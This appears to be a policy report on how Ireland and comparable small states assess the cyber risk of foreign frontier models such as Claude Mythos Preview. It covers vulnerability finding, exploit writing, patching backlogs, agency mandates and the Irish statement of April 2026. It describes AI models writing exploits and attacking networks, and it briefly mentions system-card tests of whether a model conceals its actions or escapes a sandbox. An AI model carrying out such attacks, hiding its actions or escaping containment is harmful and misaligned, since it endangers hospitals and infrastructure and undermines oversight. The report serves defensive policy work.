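# How small states assess the security risks of foreign frontier AI models: national cyber agencies and parliamentary scrutiny

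## Frontier models, software vulnerabilities and the parts of a risk assessment

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable at a given date. A small number of companies build them, most of them in the United States and China, so for nearly every other country they are foreign products. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from general release because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Governments that had played no part in making it then had to assess how it affected their own security. Within about a week, Ireland's national cyber agency (the civilian public body that leads on cyber security advice and on the response to major incidents) had issued a statement, and members of parliament had questioned officials.

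A small state assessing a foreign model did not build it and may have no means of testing it. The state also cannot recall the model as it could a contaminated medicine, because the model runs on computers abroad, and someone who uses it to attack an Irish hospital need not be in Ireland or buy anything there. Even the maker cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters it has published, because anyone with a copy can keep running it.

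### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Many machines remain unpatched for weeks or years after a patch is released, and specialists call a flaw at that stage an N-day.

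A case from the autumn of 2026 involved most of these stages. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described it on 6 November as a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. When another computer asks a Linux machine for a connection, the kernel, the core of the system, keeps some details of the request in memory. For one rare kind of request, the kernel released that memory while another part of the processor might still be reading it. An attacker who put their own data in the released memory could remotely influence what the kernel did next, without a password. The flaw had been in the code since Linux 4.4, released in 2016.

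Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported the bug, and the company stated that its Claude model had written an exploit that took full control of certain servers. A four-line fix reached the main Linux code in mid-October. However, most organisations get Linux through a distributor, and on 31 October two of the largest, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still preparing their fixes. Every server owner would then have to install them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers reachable through the network feature the exploit relied on, and he already saw people scanning the internet for what appeared to be the same bug. Hackaday had seen no mass exploitation by then.

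AI models speed up some of these stages far more than others. The slow parts for an attacker used to be finding a flaw and writing the exploit, which Farrell (2026) singles out as crucial in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*. A patch makes the second step easier, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on this step. They gave it 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked out 40 as promising, and more than half of its attempts on those produced an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas such work had taken a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw.

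Defenders can run the same search on their own code, and they can have a model sort bug reports and draft patches. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update also shows that patching lags behind discovery. Anthropic had by then reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and 75 had been patched. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic pointed out, fairly, that the customary 90 days for a repair had not yet passed.

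Once fixes are released, people who had no part in finding the vulnerabilities have to install them. In October 2026 Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in one monthly batch and attributed the volume to AI-driven bug hunting, according to the 23 October edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The previous record, set a month earlier, was nearly 1,000, about ten times the normal load. A hospital's IT department has to test and deploy these fixes with the same staff as before.

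### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), presented Mythos Preview and a programme for its defensive use. Eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

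The company claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Its best-documented case was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system with a reputation for security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. The model found it during a series of a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total.

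Anthropic was more worried about models writing exploits than about them finding vulnerabilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives exploit writing as one of the primary reasons for restricting the release of Mythos Preview. In a test on flaws already found in Firefox, the older Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Carlini and colleagues add that nobody trained the model specifically for this and that the skill came from general progress in coding and reasoning. If so, other developers' models should gain the same skill without being trained for it. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published in June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Governments could therefore rely on the restricted release only for a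 short time.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic hashes of some of its findings. A hash is a digital fingerprint that will let readers confirm later that Anthropic already held a given document in April, but it doesn't show how serious the flaw is. Anthropic also reported that hired experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of a sample of 198 reports. Results from a larger sample in Anthropic's May update were less favourable. Of 1,752 open-source findings that the model had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 90.6% as real flaws, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

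Some specialists remained unconvinced. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos was better at finding vulnerabilities than other models and objected to the missing data. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger at the start of November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. It had separately traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attacks on two of them.

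These numbers are a good reason to distrust the headline totals, but they are weaker evidence about the danger. The ledger covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source code and leaves out what the partners found and repaired in their products. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026), citing a survey by Anthropic, reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. A count of attacks on flaws that Anthropic reported also cannot show which flaws a hostile user of a similar model would find and keep secret. In the one early government test, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the model more capable than its predecessors but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

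### Five questions inside one judgement

The US standards body NIST describes risk as typically a function of the harm an event would do and the likelihood that it occurs. The likelihood of an attack aided by a frontier model depends on what the model can do, who has access to it, who intends harm, and how exposed the country's systems are. A national assessment has to cover all four of these factors as well as the damage an attack would do.

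Capability means what a model can do under stated conditions, so a summary such as "the model can break into Linux" leaves out too much. Mythos Preview found several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them. It did produce working exploits for cases where the attacker already had an ordinary user account on the machine.

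Access covers who can use a model, in which version and with which safeguards. It is distinct from capability, as the releases of November 2026 show. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks requests such as exploit writing, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Access can also change at short notice. Earlier in the year the US government suspended all access to Mythos 5, the successor of Mythos Preview, through an export control directive. Anthropic later restored it for a set of US organisations with the government's approval, according to the company's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

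Intent is what the people behind an attack want to achieve. Criminal groups mostly want money, but an Irish Times explainer on Mythos Preview noted growing concern about state-backed attackers whose purpose is disruption. Exposure is the extent to which a country's own systems contain weaknesses that an attacker could reach. Damage depends on what those systems do and how long people can manage without them.

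A hypothetical example shows how much the risk can change while the model stays the same. A hospital keeps its X-ray images on a server whose operating system no longer receives patches, and a criminal group wants to hold the hospital to ransom. A frontier model can read the patch for a newer version of the operating system, work out the flaw it fixes, and write an exploit for the old version, which shares the code and will stay unpatched. Suppose the group has a 2% chance of getting to use the model in a given year while its developer admits only vetted customers, and a 50% chance once a comparable model is on open sale with weak safeguards. Suppose also that an attack with the model succeeds 40% of the time if the server is reachable from the internet, and 5% if the hospital has moved it to an isolated part of its network. Multiplying the two chances gives the likelihood of a successful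 attack within the year.

| | Server reachable from the internet | Server isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Model restricted to vetted customers | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Comparable model on open sale | 20% | 2.5% |

The highest figure is 200 times the lowest, although the model's capabilities are the same in every case. The hospital can choose only the column, and isolating the server cuts the likelihood to an eighth in either row. It can also reduce the damage, for instance by keeping backups offline and practising a return to paper records.

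The multiplication simplifies real cases. Attackers look for easy targets, so an exposed server also raises the chance that somebody will attack. The table leaves out attacks that need no frontier model, such as the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, the HSE. The HSE afterwards contacted 90,000 people whose data the attackers may have seen. Vendors also decide when software becomes "unsupported". When Microsoft extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027, every hospital still running it became somewhat safer without doing anything.

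### Which answers a state can supply itself

To assess a model's capability, a state without a frontier developer depends on what the developer publishes, on tests by foreign institutes, or on an invitation to test the model itself. Decisions about access are also made abroad. Anthropic chooses its customers, and CNA reported that it vets each member of the least restricted tier of the programme it opened in October 2026 together with the US government. Information about intent comes from allied intelligence services, which may know which groups are acquiring such tools, and from the domestic police and the national CSIRT (computer security incident response team, the unit that receives incident reports and helps victims), which know who has been attacking local targets.

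A state has to assess exposure and damage mostly by itself. Someone abroad can count the servers reachable from the open internet, as Hutchins did, but cannot find an old machine deep inside a hospital's network by scanning from outside. A model's developer cannot estimate how many operations the hospital would cancel if that machine failed. Only the hospital and the authorities above it can find these things out, and they can start without access to any frontier model.

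The term "small state" has no agreed population limit. Here it means a state with no frontier AI developer of its own and limited means to test frontier models. Ireland is the main case, and it is compared with New Zealand, Singapore, Estonia and Norway. Larger countries are included because small states read their tests and warnings, and because they show what greater resources do and do not make possible. The United States has the developers within its jurisdiction. The United Kingdom funds an institute with £100 million and more than 100 technical staff, which had tested Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement. Australia has larger security agencies than New Zealand but also depends on foreign models. Germany has the largest population in the European Union and a substantial cyber agency, the BSI. In mid April, however, the BSI was in talks with Anthropic and had not been able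 to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

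## Which public bodies are responsible for assessing the risk

In Ireland, assessing a foreign frontier model would need input from several public bodies under different ministers. The civilian cyber agency knows most about weaknesses in Irish networks, the police and the armed forces gather intelligence, and the Department of Defence oversees planning for the loss of essential services. A confidential committee of senior officials advises the Taoiseach, the Irish prime minister, on threats to the State as a whole. None of these bodies' published mandates includes judging whether a new AI model endangers the country.

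### The National Cyber Security Centre

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is Ireland's national cyber agency. According to its April 2026 statement on Mythos Preview, it leads the management of major cyber incidents across government, advises citizens and businesses on them, and builds relationships abroad through which it can share information. The NCSC is part of the Department of Justice, Home Affairs and Migration, whose minister is Jim O'Callaghan. In March 2023 it was still part of the Department of the Environment, Climate and Communications.

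The government created the NCSC in 2011, but no Act of parliament establishes it. Regulations made in 2018 to implement the EU's first directive on network security gave it duties towards operators of essential services. Outside the sectors those regulations cover, it can urge an organisation to replace an old server but cannot order it to.

The agency's risk assessments are advisory too. Mondaq's *Cyber Threats Facing Ireland's Critical Services, Systems And Infrastructure* points out that the agency's second National Cyber Risk Assessment, published in December 2025, has no binding force. The AI risks in the assessment include those that arise when operators build language models into critical infrastructure. An attacker might hide instructions in text that the model reads, or tamper with its training data. These risks come from AI that Irish organisations install themselves. They differ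 from the risk that somebody uses a model on foreign servers to attack an Irish hospital, although the NCSC had warned since 2023 that advanced models could speed up attacks as well as defence.

O'Keeffe, in *Cybersecurity chief says Ireland is under attack right now*, describes years of neglect of the agency that began to end only with a capacity review in 2020. The government published the review in July 2021, two months after the ransomware attack on the health service, and planned to raise the agency's staff from about 25 to at least 70 within five years. In February 2026 the government promised further capacity in its digital strategy, which the Department of the Taoiseach's *Invest* (2026) summarises. The same chapter commits the government to a National AI Cyber Risk Assessment. This is the closest Irish policy comes to a standing duty to assess AI, but a periodic national survey would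 not oblige anyone to examine a particular model in the week of its release.

Doubts about resources persisted through the year. In November, Brian Honan, who heads the incident response service IRISSCERT, called on the government to address questions about the resources of the NCSC, the Defence Forces and the police cybercrime bureau, according to Help Net Security's *IRISSCON 2026 puts preparedness for cyberattacks and hybrid threats in focus* (2026).

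### What the National Cyber Security Bill would change

The National Cyber Security Bill would give the NCSC the statutory basis it lacks. O'Callaghan had secured Cabinet approval to publish the bill, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published*, but as of early December 2026 both houses of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, still had to pass it.

The Bill also implements NIS2, an EU directive that sets cyber security duties for organisations in 18 critical sectors, including health, energy and transport. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but Ireland had published only a draft by then, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Draft bill to implement EU cyber measures* (2024). In January 2026, the Irish Government's *Spring 2026 Legislation Programme published by Government Chief Whip* listed the Bill among the government's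 priorities, and work on it was still under way in the summer. In July, a week after Ireland took over the presidency of the Council of the EU, O'Keeffe's *Ireland to be referred to EU Court of Justice* (2026) reported that the European Commission would take the country to court over the delay.

Under the Bill, the NCSC could assess cyber threats to an organisation with that organisation's consent. It could also deploy sensors that monitor network traffic for signs of an attack, and share information about threats with essential service providers. The Bill would formally make the agency Ireland's computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Twelve authorities, each responsible for one sector, would check that organisations manage their risks and report incidents, with the NCSC as the lead authority. Mondaq's *Priority Tech Legislation For Irish Government* adds that the agency would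 gain enforcement powers and that the management boards of the organisations covered would have their own duties.

These powers would help the State understand its own exposure. For example, an authority that receives incident reports from every large hospital can see which old systems keep failing. But none of the powers in the minister's announcement would let the NCSC require a foreign AI developer to hand over a model or its test results.

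In November 2025 Digital Rights Ireland and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected to the Oireachtas justice committee that parts of the draft went beyond NIS2 and could affect privacy and data protection, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Concerns on ‘bulk collection’ of data in bill* (2025). Philip Lee's *Recent observations on the National Cyber Security Bill 2024 & NIS2* (2025), by a lawyer who appeared before the same committee, also describes several sections as policy choices that extend far beyond the directive's minimum. The December 2026 announcement may not end this dispute, since it mentions consent for threat assessments but not for sensors.

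### The Defence Forces and the Department of Defence

The Defence Forces' legal basis is the Defence Act 1954. Their primary cyber task is to protect their own networks and systems, according to an answer published by the Oireachtas (2024). A new Joint Cyber Defence Command was to take over that work and the management of military IT and communications. Brigadier General Mark Staunton has led the Command since 24 October 2025, according to the Defence Forces' *Joint Cyber Defence (COM JCDC)*.

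The command is planned to grow eventually to 300 personnel and to be able to attack as well as defend, according to the Irish Times' *300-strong Irish military ‘cyber command’ planned for defensive and offensive operations* (2025) and Cyber Ireland's *Cybersecurity for the Defence Sector* (2026). The Irish Times article describes a first step of 100 specially trained personnel. These were originally due in 2026, but in February 2026 the government moved the target to December 2027, according to the Irish Examiner's *Defence Forces attending world's leading cyber defence event in Estonia*. The new date may also be optimistic, because the same newspaper reported that summer that allocating the 100 could take five to ten years.

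The main obstacle is probably finding staff rather than money. The defence allocation for 2026 is €1.17 billion, up from €836 million in 2022, and includes €300 million for capital spending (McEntee, 2026, *Seanad Statement by the Minister for Defence, Helen McEntee TD*). The command's new building at McKee Barracks in Dublin costs €2.6 million, less than 1% of that capital sum, and should be finished by March 2027, according to the Irish Examiner's *€2.6m cyber defence facility expected to open in March next year* (2026). At the end of February 2025, the Defence Forces had 7,502 members against an official strength of 9,739, and their cyber strategy listed staffing as a constraint, according to the Irish Examiner's *Defence Forces faces rising cyber risks, according to new strategy*. The Department of Defence was also recruiting civilians in 2026, including a cyber lead and threat intelligence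 specialists.

The military has experience as a user of AI. The Irish Times describes a naval trial of Sea-Scan, which uses an undersea cable as a line of microphones and software to interpret the vibrations of passing ships. Naval officers also use AI to follow Russian vessels that evade sanctions, because they would never have enough analysts to do so by hand. Testing whether a system like Sea-Scan detects a ship requires a ship and a cable, but to test whether a general-purpose model can break into a hospital network, the Defence Forces would need access to the model, a cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks safely) and staff who can attack it themselves for comparison.

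The Department of Defence also has a separate civilian task relevant to damage. Regulations from 2024 require Ireland to identify the organisations that provide essential services and help them assess their risks. The department is the single point of contact for this work, according to Professional Security's *Irish resilience*, and shares responsibility for the accompanying strategy with the Office of Emergency Planning, according to Computer Weekly's *Irish government launches CNI resilience plan*. The strategy covers floods and power cuts as well as cyberattacks. This breadth is useful because a hospital without its records needs a fallback whatever the cause. The strategy's weakness is that the department only invites other departments to share their risk assessments.

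### Two committees above the agencies

The national security committee is meant to bring these separate responsibilities together. The Taoiseach described it to the Dáil, the lower house, in March 2023, when answering questions from several deputies, including O'Callaghan, who is now in charge of the NCSC. The Secretary General of the Government, a senior civil servant, chairs the committee. Its members come from the departments of foreign affairs, justice and defence, the NCSC and its parent department, the police and the Defence Forces. According to the Oireachtas' *Dáil Éireann Debate* (2023), the committee makes sure that the government hears about high-level security issues and the responses to them, but it doesn't get involved in operational detail. By long-standing policy the government doesn't discuss the committee's work in public, so a deputy who asks whether it considered Mythos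 Preview in April 2026 should not expect an answer.

The Department of Foreign Affairs leads a group on hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of open war that a foreign government can deny, such as sabotage, disinformation and cyberattacks. A frontier model would concern this group as a tool for such acts, but criminals who use the same model to extort money from a hospital fit its remit less well. Responsibility is also split between ministers. Helen McEntee took charge of both foreign affairs and defence in November 2025, while the NCSC answers to O'Callaghan.

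Ireland also has no overall national security strategy to establish which body leads when a threat crosses these boundaries. Honan warned that without one, organisations risk responding in isolation. The government was due to publish the strategy by the end of 2021, but on 4 November 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, still expected it in the "coming months" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Micheál Martin promises long-delayed National Security Strategy will tackle cyber threats*).

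### Following one question through the system

Suppose a foreign company announces a model that it considers too dangerous for general release, and a minister asks whether it endangers the State.

Ireland's NCSC would be the first to assess the risk, by reading the developer's documents and asking its foreign counterparts what they know. When it did this in April 2026, it noted that Mythos Preview was unavailable for independent testing. No Irish body has a stated duty to test what a frontier model can do in an attack, even if the developer offers access. A separate Bill would create an AI Office of Ireland as an independent statutory body, The Anglo-Celt reports, but the office would supervise the EU's AI Act, which leaves national security to the member states.

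The company, and sometimes the US government, decides who can use the model. The NCSC can raise access with its partners, and the Department of Foreign Affairs can raise it through its embassies, but neither has a published mandate to negotiate access for Irish hospitals or power companies.

Questions about intent go to An Garda Síochána, which is both the national police force and the domestic security service, and to military intelligence. Ireland has no signals intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications on the scale its larger neighbours do, so it often depends on allies for information about threats from abroad. Although Ireland is not a NATO member, its officers work with the alliance's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, which the Irish Government's *Minister Byrne visits NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence* describes as a source of expertise, research and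 training. The Cabinet also approved joining a network of military cyber response teams in the EU, according to Echo Live's *Cabinet approves Irish involvement in cyber-threat network*. These arrangements give Ireland training and technical warnings, but each partner decides whether to share its intelligence about a particular group.

Assessing exposure falls to the NCSC and, if the Bill passes, later to the twelve sectoral authorities. A draft cyber defence plan of July 2026 called the threat to Ireland "disproportionate" because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there, as O'Keeffe reported in *Draft cyber defence plan says Ireland is vulnerable to hostile groups* (2026). An attack on one of these companies could disrupt services far beyond Ireland, and the State knows less about their systems than about those of a public hospital. Assessing damage falls to the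 Department of Defence, the department responsible for each sector and the operators themselves.

The minister would then have several partial answers. The national security committee could combine them, but it has no known duty to do so for each new model and publishes nothing. So the most important gap may be at the end of the process, where no body has to produce one overall judgement, date it and revise it when the facts change. Parliamentary oversight is divided in the same way. The Oireachtas' *Committee on Defence and National Security* shadows the Department of Defence, the justice committee examined the draft Bill on the NCSC, and defence officials spoke about AI before a third committee on 14 April 2026, as RTÉ reported.

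The bodies do work together during an attack, at least in exercises. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that more than 90 people, including staff of the NCSC, the Defence Forces, the health service and the electricity company ESB, gathered at McKee Barracks for NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026. They spent seven days defending a virtual Ireland against data theft and an attack on the energy grid, with lawyers on hand. Only one of the two Irish teams lost control of its grid, for 10 or 15 minutes. This is encouraging evidence that the bodies can respond to an attack, but the newspaper found AI oddly peripheral to the exercise, and the teams did not have to decide in advance how far a new model had changed the threat.

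### How New Zealand, Singapore, Estonia and Norway divide the work

All four comparison countries have a cyber agency that works under an Act of parliament, but the agencies sit in quite different parts of government. For AI testing, the table shows whether each state belonged to the international network of AI safety institutes at its launch in November 2024, since this measure can be applied to all five states.

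| | Agency and host | Legal powers | Military role | AI testing body in the 2024 network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | NCSC, in the justice department | No statute of its own; Bill approved for publication in December 2026 | Joint Cyber Defence Command, mainly for military networks | None of its own; represented through the EU |
| New Zealand | NCSC, inside the signals intelligence agency GCSB | Intelligence and Security Act 2017; can monitor networks with consent or under a warrant | Defence Force protects its own networks | None |
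| Singapore | Cyber Security Agency, part of the Prime Minister's Office and managed by the digital ministry | Cybersecurity Act 2018; can investigate incidents and, in serious cases, order owners of computers to act | Digital and Intelligence Service, a full branch of the armed forces since 2022 | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| Estonia | Information System Authority (RIA), under the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs | Cybersecurity Act 2018; supervises essential services and public bodies and receives incident reports | Cyber Command since 2018; defence ministry owns a large cyber range | None of its own; represented through the EU |
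| Norway | National Security Authority (NSM), under the Ministry of Justice and Public Security | Security Act, in force since 2019; supervises bodies with vital national functions | Cyber Defence Force runs and protects military networks | None |

Singapore comes closest to having public bodies that can assess the whole risk. Its AI safety institute, which grew out of a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, has people who test models, and its cyber agency can compel the owner of a computer to cooperate. But a company that restricts access to its model can still refuse to let the institute test it, however skilled the institute's staff are.

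Estonia has a different advantage because its defence ministry owns Cyber Range 14, the high-security facility from which NATO runs its Cyber Coalition exercise. A state with such a range could connect a model to a copy of its own systems and watch what happens, if someone gave it the model. Ireland sends teams to train on the range, which is cheaper than building one, but if it tested models there it would depend on a partner's timetable as well as on the developer.

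Norway's cyber agency, NSM, protects systems and has run a network of sensors since the early 2000s. A separate body, the Norwegian Intelligence Service, belongs to the armed forces and collects information abroad. The two share a coordination centre with the police and the domestic security service, where analysts exchange information about individual threats. Ireland's national security committee has a similar range of members, but they and the chair are senior officials who stay out of operational detail.

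### Inside an intelligence service or outside it

New Zealand went furthest in combining civilian cyber security with intelligence work. In 2023 it moved CERT NZ, the civilian body that took reports of cyber attacks from small businesses and the public, into the Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB). The GCSB intercepts foreign communications and already housed the National Cyber Security Centre.

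A single agency makes sense for a small state because few people there understand how attackers work, and two agencies would compete for them. Analysts with security clearance can compare a local company's report with intercepted messages and recognise the same group in both. New Zealand also belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. Membership may matter more now that the US government helps decide who may use the strongest models, although it does not guarantee access to a private company's product.

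The main argument for a civilian cyber agency is that it needs organisations to admit their security weaknesses. A hospital manager may hesitate to tell an intelligence agency about unpatched servers when that agency also breaks into computers. An intelligence agency also has a conflict of interest over zero-days. If a frontier model finds one in a widely used product, the agency's defenders want the maker to fix it at once, while its intelligence collectors may want to keep it secret and use it. A model that finds hundreds of them makes this conflict more frequent.

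However, a civilian host does not remove these problems. Ireland's NCSC is civilian, and privacy groups still objected to the data it might collect. Its host department is also responsible for a planned interception law which, according to Mondaq, would create a new legal basis for covert surveillance software. Such software often depends on unrepaired flaws. An agency hosted by an intelligence service can also still publish advice. The NCSC of the United Kingdom, a much larger state, has been part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ since 2016 and publishes a great deal of it.

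A civilian agency seems better placed than an intelligence service to assess foreign models for a state in Ireland's position. An intelligence service is most useful for judging intent, but it cannot judge exposure unless the organisations that own the servers are willing to talk to it. A civilian agency can also publish its reasoning, so that hospitals can act on it and members of parliament can question it. Ireland would have to build a signals intelligence agency before it could place the NCSC inside one. A working-level centre like Norway's would need only staff from existing bodies. It could also take on a duty that none of those bodies now has, which is to write a joint judgement on each major model.

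## Assessments made from published documents

Reading published documents is the cheapest way for a small state to assess a foreign model, and in the first days after an announcement it may be the only way. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued its statement on Mythos Preview on 13 April 2026, six days after Anthropic's announcement. The agency said it had reviewed the published technical material and that the model was not available for independent testing.

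That description applied to Ireland but not to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, mentions government organisations among the outside testers. UK AISI published its own findings the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

### The claims in the Irish statement

The agency judged that the capabilities Anthropic described "appear to represent a significant change" in how people find and patch vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own comparisons supported this. Carlini and colleagues had run Mythos Preview and two predecessors on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two mildest grades, more than twice as many as either older model, and took complete control of ten fully patched programs, which neither older model did.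 An outsider would also want to see results from other companies' models on the same code, and a count of false alarms, before being confident in the judgment.

The claim has held up well. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. If Schneier is right that Mythos is no better at finding flaws than other models, the change is larger than the agency thought, because attackers can buy some of those models.

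However, the Irish statement covers only finding and patching flaws. It omits exploits, which the published material emphasized most. Carlini and colleagues wrote that models already on general sale were extremely competent at finding flaws but much less effective at exploiting them. A hospital manager who read only the Irish statement would learn that more patches were coming, but not that an attacker with such a model could turn a published patch into a working attack, sometimes in less than a day.

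The agency also claimed that "the advantage is with cyber defenders" for now. It based this on the list of organisations with access, around 40 technology companies according to RTÉ's *Irish cybersecurity watchdog issues update on new Anthropic AI model*. But defenders benefit from a discovery only once they have installed the fix. Carlini and colleagues were more cautious, expecting defenders to benefit in the long run but warning that attackers could benefit first if developers released such models carelessly.

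To support its claim, the NCSC would have needed figures on how fast vendors write patches and how fast Irish organisations install them. The published figures on patch writing are poor. Five months into Project Glasswing, VulnCheck had counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. By the start of November, it had counted almost 12,000 more findings but only 15 more fixes. Its count leaves out vendors such as Mozilla, which repaired their own products much faster. The claim was therefore probably right about the companies with access, but nobody has shown that it was right about the Irish organisations the statement addressed.

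The agency's safest claim was its forecast that organisations should expect faster disclosure of vulnerabilities. Anthropic had announced that it held thousands of unreported flaws and had set deadlines for publishing them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, reported that on 22 May the company's dashboard showed 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 open-source projects, with patches for 97 of the flaws. The British cyber agency advised organisations of every size to prepare for a "vulnerability patch wave", according to Computer Weekly, and Microsoft released record batches of patches in the autumn. The Irish agency also gave useful advice, telling organisations to review their inventories and look for unsupported components, which will not receive patches. It did not estimate how many more patches to expect,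 though an IT department needs to know whether to plan for twice the usual number or ten times.

Finally, the agency called Anthropic's decision to restrict the model "a responsible approach". This is a judgement about what a company owes to others, which no technical document can establish. Restriction gave vendors time to repair their products before similar models spread, but a private company chose who got that time. The system card states that the decision did not stem from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, so the policy would not oblige Anthropic to restrict a similar model in future.

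The NCSC recognised part of this problem and encouraged developers to make such models available to trusted industry and government partners around the world, and to involve national CSIRTs. Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The head start was short, as Australia's signals intelligence and cyber agency, ASD (2026), was already naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as another capable new model on 30 April. The NCSC's praise was defensible at the time, but it appeared in the same paragraph as its request for wider access.

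### Why "no indication" is weak evidence

The agency's remaining claim was that it saw "no indication that a comparable autonomous vulnerability discovery capability" was available to attackers. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the agency would have been to notice such a capability if attackers had it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Let *p* be the probability, before looking, that some hostile group has the capability, and let *d* be the probability that the agency would notice if one did. If the agency never raises a false alarm and notices nothing, the probability that a group has the capability becomes

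*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose *p* is 20% and an agency has noticed nothing. It can lower its estimate to 2.4% if it had a 90% chance of noticing a problem, but only to 18.4% if it had a 10% chance.

Ireland was probably much nearer the second case. An attacker can search for flaws on their own computers, where Irish sensors can't detect the activity. When the attacker exploits a flaw, the victim at most sees an intrusion, and can seldom tell from it whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. A zero-day is also hard to spot because it matches no known attack pattern.

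The NCSC's *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* (2025), published four months earlier, described "gaps in national-level situational awareness" and warned that attacks crossing several sectors could develop undetected until their effects were widespread. It recommended extending the agency's sensor network to more organisations. The EU's wider incident reporting duties had not yet started in Ireland. Allied intelligence may have supplied better evidence, but the statement doesn't mention any.

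The published documents also gave reasons to doubt the claim as the agency worded it. Carlini and colleagues had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could buy. In its 30 April update, ASD added that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos Preview's discoveries with cheap open-weight models. Reproducing a discovery is easier than making it, because the researchers already know there is something to find. Even so, the Irish claim would have been safer had it been about writing exploits, where the gap between Mythos Preview and the public models was large.

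By late 2026 the claim was out of date in either form, because safeguards are now the only thing preventing any customer of Fable 5.2 from using the model to write exploits. An agency could make such claims more useful by publishing their basis, including what share of essential services its sensors cover, how many partner agencies it asked, and what it would expect to see if the answer were yes.

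Agreement between agencies is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Cyber Security Centre (CSC) of the Isle of Man, a self-governing British dependency, issued its *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026) three days after Ireland's statement. The CSC saw "no immediate threat", expected disclosures to accelerate over the coming months, and told organisations to prioritise their "patching discipline", a phrase the Irish agency had also used. The two agencies may have drawn on the same documents, or one may have read the other's statement. In either case, a third government should count the two statements as roughly one piece of evidence.

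### What a system card contains and who checks it

A system card is a developer's report on a new model, covering what it can do, how it behaves and why the company released it or held it back. The card for Mythos Preview has about 245 pages. It describes tests related to chemical and biological weapons, the automation of AI research, and whether the model conceals its actions or breaks rules, and it includes an assessment of the model's welfare. The cyber security chapter is seven pages long and refers readers to the separate post by Carlini and colleagues for details.

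Those seven pages are some of the most useful evidence for a national agency because they report what outside testers found. The model was the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. Anthropic concluded that it could carry out whole attacks without help on small business networks with weak security. It failed in another simulation, of the kind of equipment that runs factories and power stations. It also found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted programs. An Irish agency could use these results to set a rough priority, starting with small organisations that have old software and few defences.

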